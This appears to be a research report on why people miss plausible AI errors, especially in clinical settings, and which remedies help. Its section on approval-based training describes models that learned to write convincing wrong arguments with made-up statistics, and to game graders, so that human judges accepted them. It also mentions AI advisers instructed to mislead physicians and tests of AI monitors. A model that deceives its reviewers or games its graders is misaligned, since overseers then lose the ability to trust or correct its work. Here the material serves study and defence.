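A model can improve and still give its users more errors to catch. Suppose an early model gets 10 of 100 sums right, gives 30 wrong totals and produces gibberish for the other 60. Its successor gets 50 right, gives 48 wrong totals and declines to answer two. The successor is far more useful, but its user has 48 wrong totals to catch instead of 30. Wrong totals have also risen from 33% of failures (30 of 90) to 96% (48 of 50). The successor no longer produces gibberish, which was the easiest failure to catch because nobody mistakes it for a total.

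Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty at which people could safely assume the models were right, so people could not protect themselves by checking only the answers to questions that looked hard. The models could do very long sums and still get simple ones wrong, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on medium and hard questions.

In a separate study, the researchers asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right. People often accepted wrong answers, and they did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, even though they could tell which questions were hard. They did well only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. Unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" is difficult, but anyone who reads the answer "acknowledgements" can check the letters in a few seconds. Checking the largest city within 98 km of Altea requires a map and a list of populations.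 A question's difficulty seems to have mattered less than how easily people could check the answer.

Most of the participants were not experts. The results show what they missed at each level of difficulty, but not whether they missed more from newer models. The models tested are also obsolete, and the study left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, as leading models now do. Zhou and colleagues later collected anecdotal examples of similar failures in models from late 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

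### How often leading models guess in 2026

The move towards guessing has not continued in every model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on a broad range of topics and measures how often they guess when they don't know the answer. It calculates this "hallucination rate" as in the invented example, dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The November figures below come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

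| Model | Month of result (2026) | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

The differences in how often models guess have little to do with overall ability. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 score 60 and 59 on Artificial Analysis' general index, but Opus guesses more than four times as often. The lowest guessing rate on the leaderboard in the firm's *All evaluations* is 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. How often a model abstains therefore seems to depend largely on how its developer trained it.

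Two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but differ in how often they answer the other 40 wrongly instead of declining. If that rate is 59%, a reviewer has about 24 errors to catch. If it is 4%, the reviewer has one or two. Either way, the user lacks a right answer to 40 questions, but the user of the second model can usually see this because the model declines to answer.

Abstaining also has drawbacks, as it did for the clinicians who left out needed treatment when an AI withheld its prediction. A model that rarely guesses can still give incomplete answers. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about computer code because, according to Artificial Analysis, it was more likely to omit key facts.

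### Absurd errors have not disappeared

Current models still make mistakes that a competent person can spot at once. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer tasks. Models have improved a good deal since then, so some of those weaknesses may be gone.

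Some errors by recent models are easy to notice. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested twelve models three times each on automating assessment in medical education. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run, which a teacher would notice immediately. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet has great difficulty working out what its user wants. That is one commentator's judgement, but a user who asks for one thing and receives another will often notice without checking any facts.

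In medicine, the remaining errors may be more plausible. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found that all five models answered nearly every multiple-choice question correctly. Their mistakes were concentrated in questions where the science was still changing or where the model had to update a probability, as a geneticist does when a negative test lowers the chance that someone carries a gene. Doctors can easily get both kinds of question wrong too. Models from different developers also gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so a doctor who consulted a second model could find the first model's mistake confirmed.

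None of this shows how the mix of errors has changed since 2023. A model that gets more questions right may simply make fewer obvious errors and fewer hard-to-spot ones. To measure the mix, researchers would need to test old and new models on the same clinical cases and sort the errors by how easily a doctor could spot them.

### How approval can reward a hidden mistake

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the model so that the program predicts high ratings for its answers. The method works as intended when people can recognise a good answer, but it rewards bad answers when people mistake them for good ones.

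Suppose the raters catch 82% of absurd errors and 27% of plausible ones, as in the paediatric discharge trial, and approve the rest. When a model can't find the right answer, they would approve a plausible error 73% of the time and an absurd one 18% of the time. If they approved "I don't know" only 30% of the time, a plausible error would win more approval than that too. Training on these ratings would therefore favour plausible errors, even if nobody wanted a misleading model. This effect is stronger than selection, in which hard-to-spot errors survive because nobody reports them, since training can make such errors more common.

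Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, using two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with ratings of answers and arguments for this kind of task, and the other with general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots' replies.

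The researchers then recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the answers, and ten students who knew the programming language Python to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

The training raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. The catch rates below cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the drop.

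| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs caught, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from the same kind of task | 59% → 35% | 43% → 59% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 53% → 30% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs | 70% → 52% | 31% → 46% |

In the first row, the judges ended up wrong about whether an answer was correct 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. In the second row, missed errors rose by 23 points but mistaken judgements overall rose by only seven, which suggests that the judges missed more errors partly because they had become more willing to approve any answer, including correct ones.

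The judges put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. On the questions, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's outputs had changed. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and the invented evidence was more convincing. One argument included made-up statistics, and a judge gave them as the reason for agreeing with it.

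The programs changed similarly. The trained model made fewer of the common mistakes that the judges looked for first, and its code was harder to read, so the judges relied more on running a few tests of their own. Its wrong programs could pass all of these tests, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program fooled the judges and the untrained model's did not, even though the trained model's passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the other.

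This experiment shows that the effect can occur, but it doesn't estimate how large the effect is in current systems. The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Instead of having people judge the programs directly, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because the judges in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests each. A developer who used a stricter reward might see a smaller effect. When the researchers rewarded the models for correctness itself, the models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

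Developers can reward correctness where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. For a draft reply to a patient, the easiest signal to collect is whether the doctor sent it. But doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues sent many erroneous drafts unedited, and a developer who counted each of those as approval would train the model to give stomach-bug advice for a child with diabetic ketoacidosis. Replacing the doctor with an AI grader might not solve the problem, since a model can also learn to write answers that the grader scores highly even when they are wrong. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra has learned to do this.

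### Do people catch less than they used to?

Wen and colleagues come closest to following the same reviewers as a model changes, because many of their judges assessed outputs from before and after a stage of training. Most of those judges made more mistakes on the model's outputs after the training: 71% and 76% of them on the two sets of questions, and 90% on the programs. But the study covers one small model and a single stage of training, so it does not compare the models a hospital might have used in 2023 with those it could use in 2026.

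The clinical experiments differ too much in participants, tasks and errors to show how human checking has changed as models have become stronger. To measure a trend, researchers would need to give the same doctors comparable cases with real errors from several generations of models, along with enough correct advice for comparison. They would have to mix the generations, because doctors who saw the old models first would have gained practice by the time they reached the new ones.

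In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) report on 225 physicians whose AI adviser, unlike Wen's models, was instructed to mislead them. Most of the physicians made at least one harmful decision, and few reported anything unusual.

### When the adviser is better than the reviewer

Stronger models also change what a reviewer can contribute. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which publishes some of the hardest diagnostic puzzles in medicine. The system was right in 83% of the cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult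 reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or whole teams would normally handle such difficult cases. The study was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

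The published comparison is between doctors working alone and the AI working alone, so it does not show what would happen if one of these physicians reviewed the AI's diagnoses. A rough calculation gives some idea. In 1,000 of the hard cases, the AI would be right 830 times and wrong 170 times. Suppose a generalist rejects half of the wrong diagnoses and 10% of the right ones, which is better than people did in most of the experiments on plausible errors. If she then finds the right diagnosis in 36% of the cases where she rejected a wrong one, she corrects about 31 diagnoses. But she also rejects 83 correct ones, so the number of correct diagnoses falls from 830 to about 778.

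That is still more than twice the 360 she would get right alone, so the advice helps her a lot, but by this count her review of it doesn't help. She would break even only if she rejected no more than about 4% of the correct diagnoses. A specialist who found the right answer 80% of the time after rejecting a wrong diagnosis would correct 68 diagnoses but still lose 83 that had been correct.

The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Cases that the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average, so 36% may be too high. But rejecting a wrong diagnosis can save a patient from a dangerous treatment even if nobody finds the right one, and on a ward the rejection would often lead to another test or a call to a specialist. The physician may also know something that the AI was not told, such as how ill the patient looks, which she can't use in a simulated case.

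In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to lower its performance.

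Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and cover many tasks besides medicine, including some where people and AI created something together instead of choosing an answer. They measure average performance, which gives no extra weight to rare disasters. But the pattern fits the heart-sound experiment, in which participants did worse than a mostly accurate AI working alone. It also suggests that human review will add less accuracy as more AI advisers outperform their reviewers, unless the reviewers have information the AI lacks or learn to reject much less of its good advice.

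This can happen even when the adviser is not especially powerful. Song and colleagues tested a discharge-note assistant at a hospital in Seoul. It used a language model with eight billion parameters, which they had adapted with 592 of the hospital's own cases. Blinded evaluators rated three versions of each note out of 5.

| Average rating | Written by hand | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited by a physician |
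|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The AI's unedited drafts scored highest for completeness and correctness, and the physicians' edits did not change their overall usefulness. Even after editing, the notes were more similar to the AI's drafts than to notes the same physicians had written by hand.

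It is safer to conclude that half a minute of editing brought no measurable gain in accuracy than that the physicians damaged the notes. The differences between the edited and unedited drafts were about a tenth of a point. The evaluators also saw each draft six times, once beside each physician's versions, so they may have begun to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were still more concise, but the other differences were no longer significant. The evaluators also agreed only weakly with one another about correctness.

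The effect of editing differed from the average depending on the kind of case. Editing made the notes more useful than the drafts when emergency physicians had managed the patient by themselves, but the evaluators preferred the unedited drafts when the patient had also needed a specialist. The physicians may have improved the notes within their own specialty and cut things they should have kept in the other notes, although 50 cases provide only weak evidence for this.

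Averages also barely reflect the correction that probably mattered most. Every physician except the least experienced deleted the invented splint and dressing, which appeared in only one note in 50. Otherwise, the next doctor to read that note would have believed that the patient had received the treatment.

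## What helps people catch plausible errors?

To catch an error, a doctor has to suspect the advice, decide to check it, find the right answer and override the AI. Most remedies help with only one or two of these steps. Suppose doctors suspect 40% of plausible errors, check 80% of those, find the right answer in half of the cases they check, and then override the AI 90% of the time. They would catch about 14% of the errors. Making them suspicious of every error would raise that only to 36%, because they would still fail to find the right answer in half of their checks.

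Several obvious remedies have not worked well. A 20-hour course on AI did not protect physicians from the AI's errors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. When an AI withheld its doubtful predictions, clinicians left out needed treatment. Exposing people to the software's failures, teaching them about automation bias or prompting them to verify its output had little success in the older studies that Lyell and colleagues list. Some participants in such experiments looked up enough information to expose an error but still followed the advice.

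### Explanations that are quick to check

Doctors in the intensive care simulation did not clearly look more at the AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe, though explanations should make advice easier to check. Each dose came with four kinds of explanation, including the patient details that had influenced the AI most and examples from its training data. Nagendran and colleagues used eye-tracking with 19 of the doctors. Their eyes settled on each explanation an average of 94 times after unsafe advice and 75 times after safe advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a group. The doctors rated the explanations as useful overall (3.2 out of 4), but their ratings of each kind were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

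Explanations had little chance to help in the experiment, however, because the researchers showed the same ones with the safe and the unsafe dose for each patient. A doctor who studied them closely would have found no clue that the dose was wrong. The heat maps in Jabbour's trial could have revealed that the model was biased, but they made no clear difference either.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that such results occur because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In their view, an explanation helps only if checking it takes much less work than solving the problem alone. They tested this with 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted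 on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

The highlighted route reduced the number of wrong suggestions people accepted only in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone but where the line was still easy to follow. It also made participants more accurate overall on those mazes, so they were not simply rejecting more suggestions. A written version of the same route ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation, probably because tracing it through the maze took a lot of effort. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the participants who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion, but there were only 15 of them.

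A wrong route through a maze has a visible flaw, but a persuasive argument for the wrong diagnosis may not. The closest medical equivalent to the maze route is probably an explanation that points to its evidence. If an AI recommends penicillin and links to the allergy entry in the patient's notes, a doctor can check that entry in seconds. Pointing to evidence helps less when the AI has overlooked something. A model that missed the signs of ketoacidosis in a parent's message will not highlight them, and will probably highlight the passages about vomiting instead.

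### Deciding before seeing the advice

A doctor who makes her own diagnosis first has something to compare the AI's answer with, which should make her more likely to suspect it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think about a decision before they can accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 online participants, who had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographed meals.

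A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under cognitive forcing, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The three designs gave similar results, so the table combines them.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
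|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, although people still did much better on those meals without any AI. But cognitive forcing barely changed overall accuracy, so people must have made less use of the AI's correct advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants chose the correct ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and about 67% under cognitive forcing.

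At those rates, cognitive forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, cognitive forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, and they assume all mistakes are equally harmful.

The remedy also helped participants more if they enjoyed demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, people generally did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

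In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. The AI gave its opinion before the physician in one group and after the physician in the other. The system then compared the two opinions and commented on each diagnosis.

Physicians who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85%. Those who gave their own first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards, and their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This seems to be only weak evidence against deciding first, because the AI alone scored at least as well as either group did with its help, so anything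 that moved physicians towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. The trial did not include planted errors or measure how often physicians caught the AI's mistakes.

Everett and colleagues also found a problem with asking an AI for a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. The AI had apparently anchored on what the physician wrote. A physician whose first diagnosis is wrong may then take the AI's agreement as confirmation. An easy fix is to withhold the physician's diagnoses from the AI until it has given its own.

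### Warnings about particular cases

General warnings make people follow an AI less. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found no sign that these warnings worked better against false alarms than against missed problems. A general warning doesn't help a doctor decide which recommendation to doubt. A warning attached to a particular case could help her tell good advice from bad.

In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues reported a trial of such warnings in 72 physicians with AI training (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). Some of them saw a traffic-light rating beside each of the LLM's recommendations, averaged from the judgements of three other models. The ratings raised physicians' scores by 7.6 percentage points. This gain is substantial given that flawed advice lowered diagnostic reasoning scores by about 14 points in the group's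 earlier trial, although the two trials are not directly comparable.

Ratings from other AI models help people catch an adviser's errors only if those models don't make the same mistakes. Suppose an adviser gives 100 wrong recommendations, and each of three checking models wrongly approves 20 of them. If the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, on average fewer than one of the 100 will be approved by all three. But if each checker approves the same 20, because those errors come from an outdated guideline that every model learned in training, all 20 will be approved by all three.

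Suppose also that doctors catch 30% of errors without ratings, but with ratings they catch 60% of the errors given a red light and 10% of those given a green one. The ratings then raise the total caught from 30 to 40. But doctors catch only four of the 40 shared errors, down from 12, because the green light reassures them.

Different models probably share many of their plausible errors. The models tested in medical genetics tended to give the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a human reviewer and a second model may also rely on the same incorrect reference material, in which case all three will agree. A hospital could reduce this risk by giving the second model different information, such as the original laboratory results instead of the first model's summary.

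### AI reviewers and debate

AI reviewers can be very good at finding errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) inserted 100 errors into ten scientific papers, but the models found the first set so easily that the test was useless. To make the errors subtle enough, the researchers also had to delete text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure.

Two other studies found that AI reviewers defer to false information much as people do. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) gave four Claude models yes-or-no questions about medical images. After a model answered, it received a finding that contradicted the correct answer. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, abandoned one of 13 correct answers when the finding came from a software tool, but 10 of 13 when it was a sentence attributed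 to a radiologist.

The pilot used only 20 questions, and the two versions differed in format as well as source, so the radiologist's name may not be what changed the model's answers. But the models' written reasons almost never mentioned the conflict. In one case, Claude Opus 5 first described the diaphragm's normal curve, then reported that the curve was gone after it was given the false finding. A doctor who read only the second answer would see a confident description of the image and no sign that the model had earlier described it differently.

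Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found a similar weakness in models that look for security flaws in computer code. They gave the models notes from a code-analysis program, some of them false. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the share of real flaws the models found by up to 19 percentage points. When a note wrongly listed a check as missing, the models often looked for the check and disputed the note. False reassurance did more damage because the models had less reason to investigate it.

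Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the model which notes had failed, worked better than telling the models to be careful. Those warnings did not reliably help. The separate check raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances and did not reduce it when they were true. The gain for a second model was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The equivalent in a hospital would be to check each factual statement in a draft against the patient's record before asking a model whether the draft's conclusion is right.

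An AI critic can also point out possible mistakes and leave the decision to a person. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

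In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them, so each adviser has a reason to expose the other's plausible errors. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they could not read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate between LLMs, compared with 60% without one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used human debaters, and judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that might be wrong. However, the earlier *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found no benefit.

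In the two successful experiments, debaters could quote the story to support their claims, and the judge could check the quotations quickly. A debate about the patient with chest pain would help only if one side thought of condition E and could point to evidence for it.

### Planted errors

A hospital could also slip known errors into the AI's advice so that reviewers don't get used to a system that is nearly always right. Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener spots it, a message explains that it was a test. The planted threats make dangerous items seem more common, which should counter the tendency to miss rare targets.

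In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added one test display for every five ordinary ones, each containing a T and followed by feedback, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below about 2%.

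But the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, test displays helped mainly with the letter that appeared in them most often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an earlier experiment in which seeing water bottles often did not help people find rare guns. Planted errors involving drug allergies might therefore help doctors catch other allergy errors but do little to help them catch wrong diagnoses.

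*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also tested whether planted cases could replace the second reader who checks each mammogram in Australian screening. The participants were young adults looking for simulated tumours, and planting extra tumours raised the share of images with one from 4% to 44%. Compared with double reading, participants in the more realistic of the two experiments found more real tumours but also raised more false alarms, and they were about as good at distinguishing images with tumours from those without. The researchers advised against a clinical trial, although a second reader is a demanding standard for planted cases to meet.

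*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of tests of seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Making people answer more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. In other studies, bursts improved the accuracy of baggage screeners and of specialists who examine cervical cells, but the effect seems to fade within a few dozen cases.

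Plausible errors are also hard to plant. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners recognise some planted threats because the image looks artificial or because the weapon is somewhere no terrorist would put it. Doctors already catch twelvefold overdoses, so planting those in a hospital would not train them to catch plausible errors.

Planted errors could also make doctors reject good advice, as visible failures did in the older target-detection experiments. Telling doctors which errors were planted might limit this effect.

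No clinical trial appears to have tested planting errors in AI advice as a safeguard. A 2026 review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, proposes training clinicians in simulations with deliberately wrong recommendations. AI companies have a similar gap in their own safety checks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that outside testers have planted failures to see what companies' AI monitors miss, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who handle the monitors' alerts.

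Planted errors can be used to measure how many errors doctors catch, even if they do not make doctors more vigilant. Clinical laboratories already have to test samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside patients' samples. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* recommends specifying in advance what kind of error a test covers and counting false alarms as well as misses. A hospital that did both could find out whether its reviewers are a real safeguard, at least against the kinds of error it planted. It would need software that reveals each planted error before the order can reach a patient.

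### Checks that need no noticing

A computer can sometimes check an answer even when nobody suspects it is wrong. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, is small on the page but can invalidate everything after it.

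The mathematics blog Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs written as computer code. A program such as Lean checks every step of such a proof against fixed logical rules. If a wrong sign breaks the argument, the program rejects the proof, however convincing it looks to a reader. People still have to check that the theorem in the code matches the one in the manuscript, but they no longer have to search a long argument for mistakes.

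Few medical recommendations allow this kind of check. A program can confirm that a drug does not conflict with a recorded allergy, that a dose is within the permitted range, or that a report names the same side of the body throughout. It cannot prove that a patient has condition A, because the evidence is incomplete and several diseases may fit it. It also depends on the record, so even a correct check will miss an allergy that nobody entered.

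Where such rules exist, software that checks them automatically can help a great deal, even if it sometimes fails. Based on figures from Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, alerts would reduce the number of unsafe medicines that students missed as long as the software caught more than about 41% of them.

A routine test can also catch some wrong diagnoses. If a clinic measured blood sugar and ketones in every child with vomiting and certain other symptoms, the results could reveal ketoacidosis even if both the AI and the doctor suspected a stomach bug. Most of those tests would be unnecessary, and someone would have to choose the symptoms well, but the doctor would not have to doubt a draft that looked right.

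### Who gets the blame for disagreeing

A doctor may suspect an error and still follow the AI because disagreeing seems riskier. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research suggesting that this fear is reasonable. In the study, published in NEJM AI in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 members of the public act as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality.

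Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports how jurors judged two cases. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed, 56% of jurors sided with the patient if AI wasn't mentioned, 50% if an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% if the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. When a radiologist missed a lung cancer that an AI had found, and had disagreed with the AI, 79% sided with the patient.

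The AI was right in these disagreements, so the study doesn't show that juries punish doctors for catching an AI's errors. A doctor who correctly overrules an AI will seldom have an injured patient who could sue. But she has to decide before she knows who is right. Even if she is 95% sure that the AI's warning is false, she may order another scan, because an unnecessary scan is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed bleed. Doctors will therefore probably accept more of the AI's false alarms. Bernstein told Axios he was concerned about this kind of defensive medicine.

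The pressure to accept wrong advice may be strongest when the advice looks normal. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 Americans to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommended chemotherapy dose for a cancer patient, who then came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants rated accepting its advice as more reasonable than rejecting it (5.45 against 4.74 out of 7). When it recommended something unusual, they rated both choices about equally reasonable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had earlier found the same pattern using the same scenarios with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*.

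The result also held among 248 German physicians, which matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. A plausible error will often look like standard care, as the treatment for condition A did. A doctor who rejected it would therefore be making the choice that both the public and other doctors judged most harshly.

Hospitals and courts can reduce this pressure. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later study by Bernstein's group, in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found him at fault if he had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if he had also read it beforehand. Reading the scan first may therefore protect doctors in court as well as help them form their own view. Jurors who knew how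 often the AI made mistakes were also less likely to blame the radiologist.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Depending on their terms, such laws could make it safer for doctors to disagree with an AI, or give them less reason to check its advice.

Direct rewards can encourage people to check an AI's suggestions. In the maze experiments, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent. But a prize for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because most workers did not expect to win it. Neither result shows how to reward doctors, who usually cannot learn straight away whether they were right.

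### The remedies in order of evidence

The remedies below are ranked by how directly research has shown that they help people reject wrong advice. More weight is given to studies of clinicians and to studies that also measured how people responded to good advice.

| Remedy | Strongest evidence | Effect on the use of good advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic checks | Experiment with 120 medical students | No loss when alerts were correct, large loss after false alarms |
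| 2. Warnings about particular cases | Randomised trial with 72 physicians | Depends on how often the ratings are wrong |
| 3. Deciding first | Experiment with 199 lay people | About 5 points fewer correct answers |
| 4. AI critics and debate | Experiments with lay judges and programmers | Critics raise some false alarms |
| 5. Explanations | Maze experiments with 731 lay people | Better overall accuracy on hard mazes |
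| 6. Planted errors | Visual search experiments, some with professionals | More false alarms in several studies |
| 7. Changes to liability | Mock juries | Unknown |

Automatic checks rank first because they work even if the doctor suspects nothing, but they cover only errors that break a clear rule. Warnings have the best evidence among the remedies that could help with a wrong diagnosis, though that evidence is one trial of 72 physicians. Having doctors decide before they see the AI's advice ranks below warnings because the trial with clinicians didn't test whether they caught more errors.

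Debate and explanations could swap ranks. Debate has worked on difficult questions with persuasive arguments on both sides, which resemble plausible medical errors more than mazes do. Explanations have been tested more with doctors, but those tests mostly found no benefit. Planted errors rank low as a way to make doctors more vigilant, but they would be one of the best ways to test whether the other remedies work in a particular hospital. Liability ranks last because the mock juries show how people judge a doctor who disagreed with an AI, and nobody has yet shown that changing those judgements leads doctors to catch more errors.
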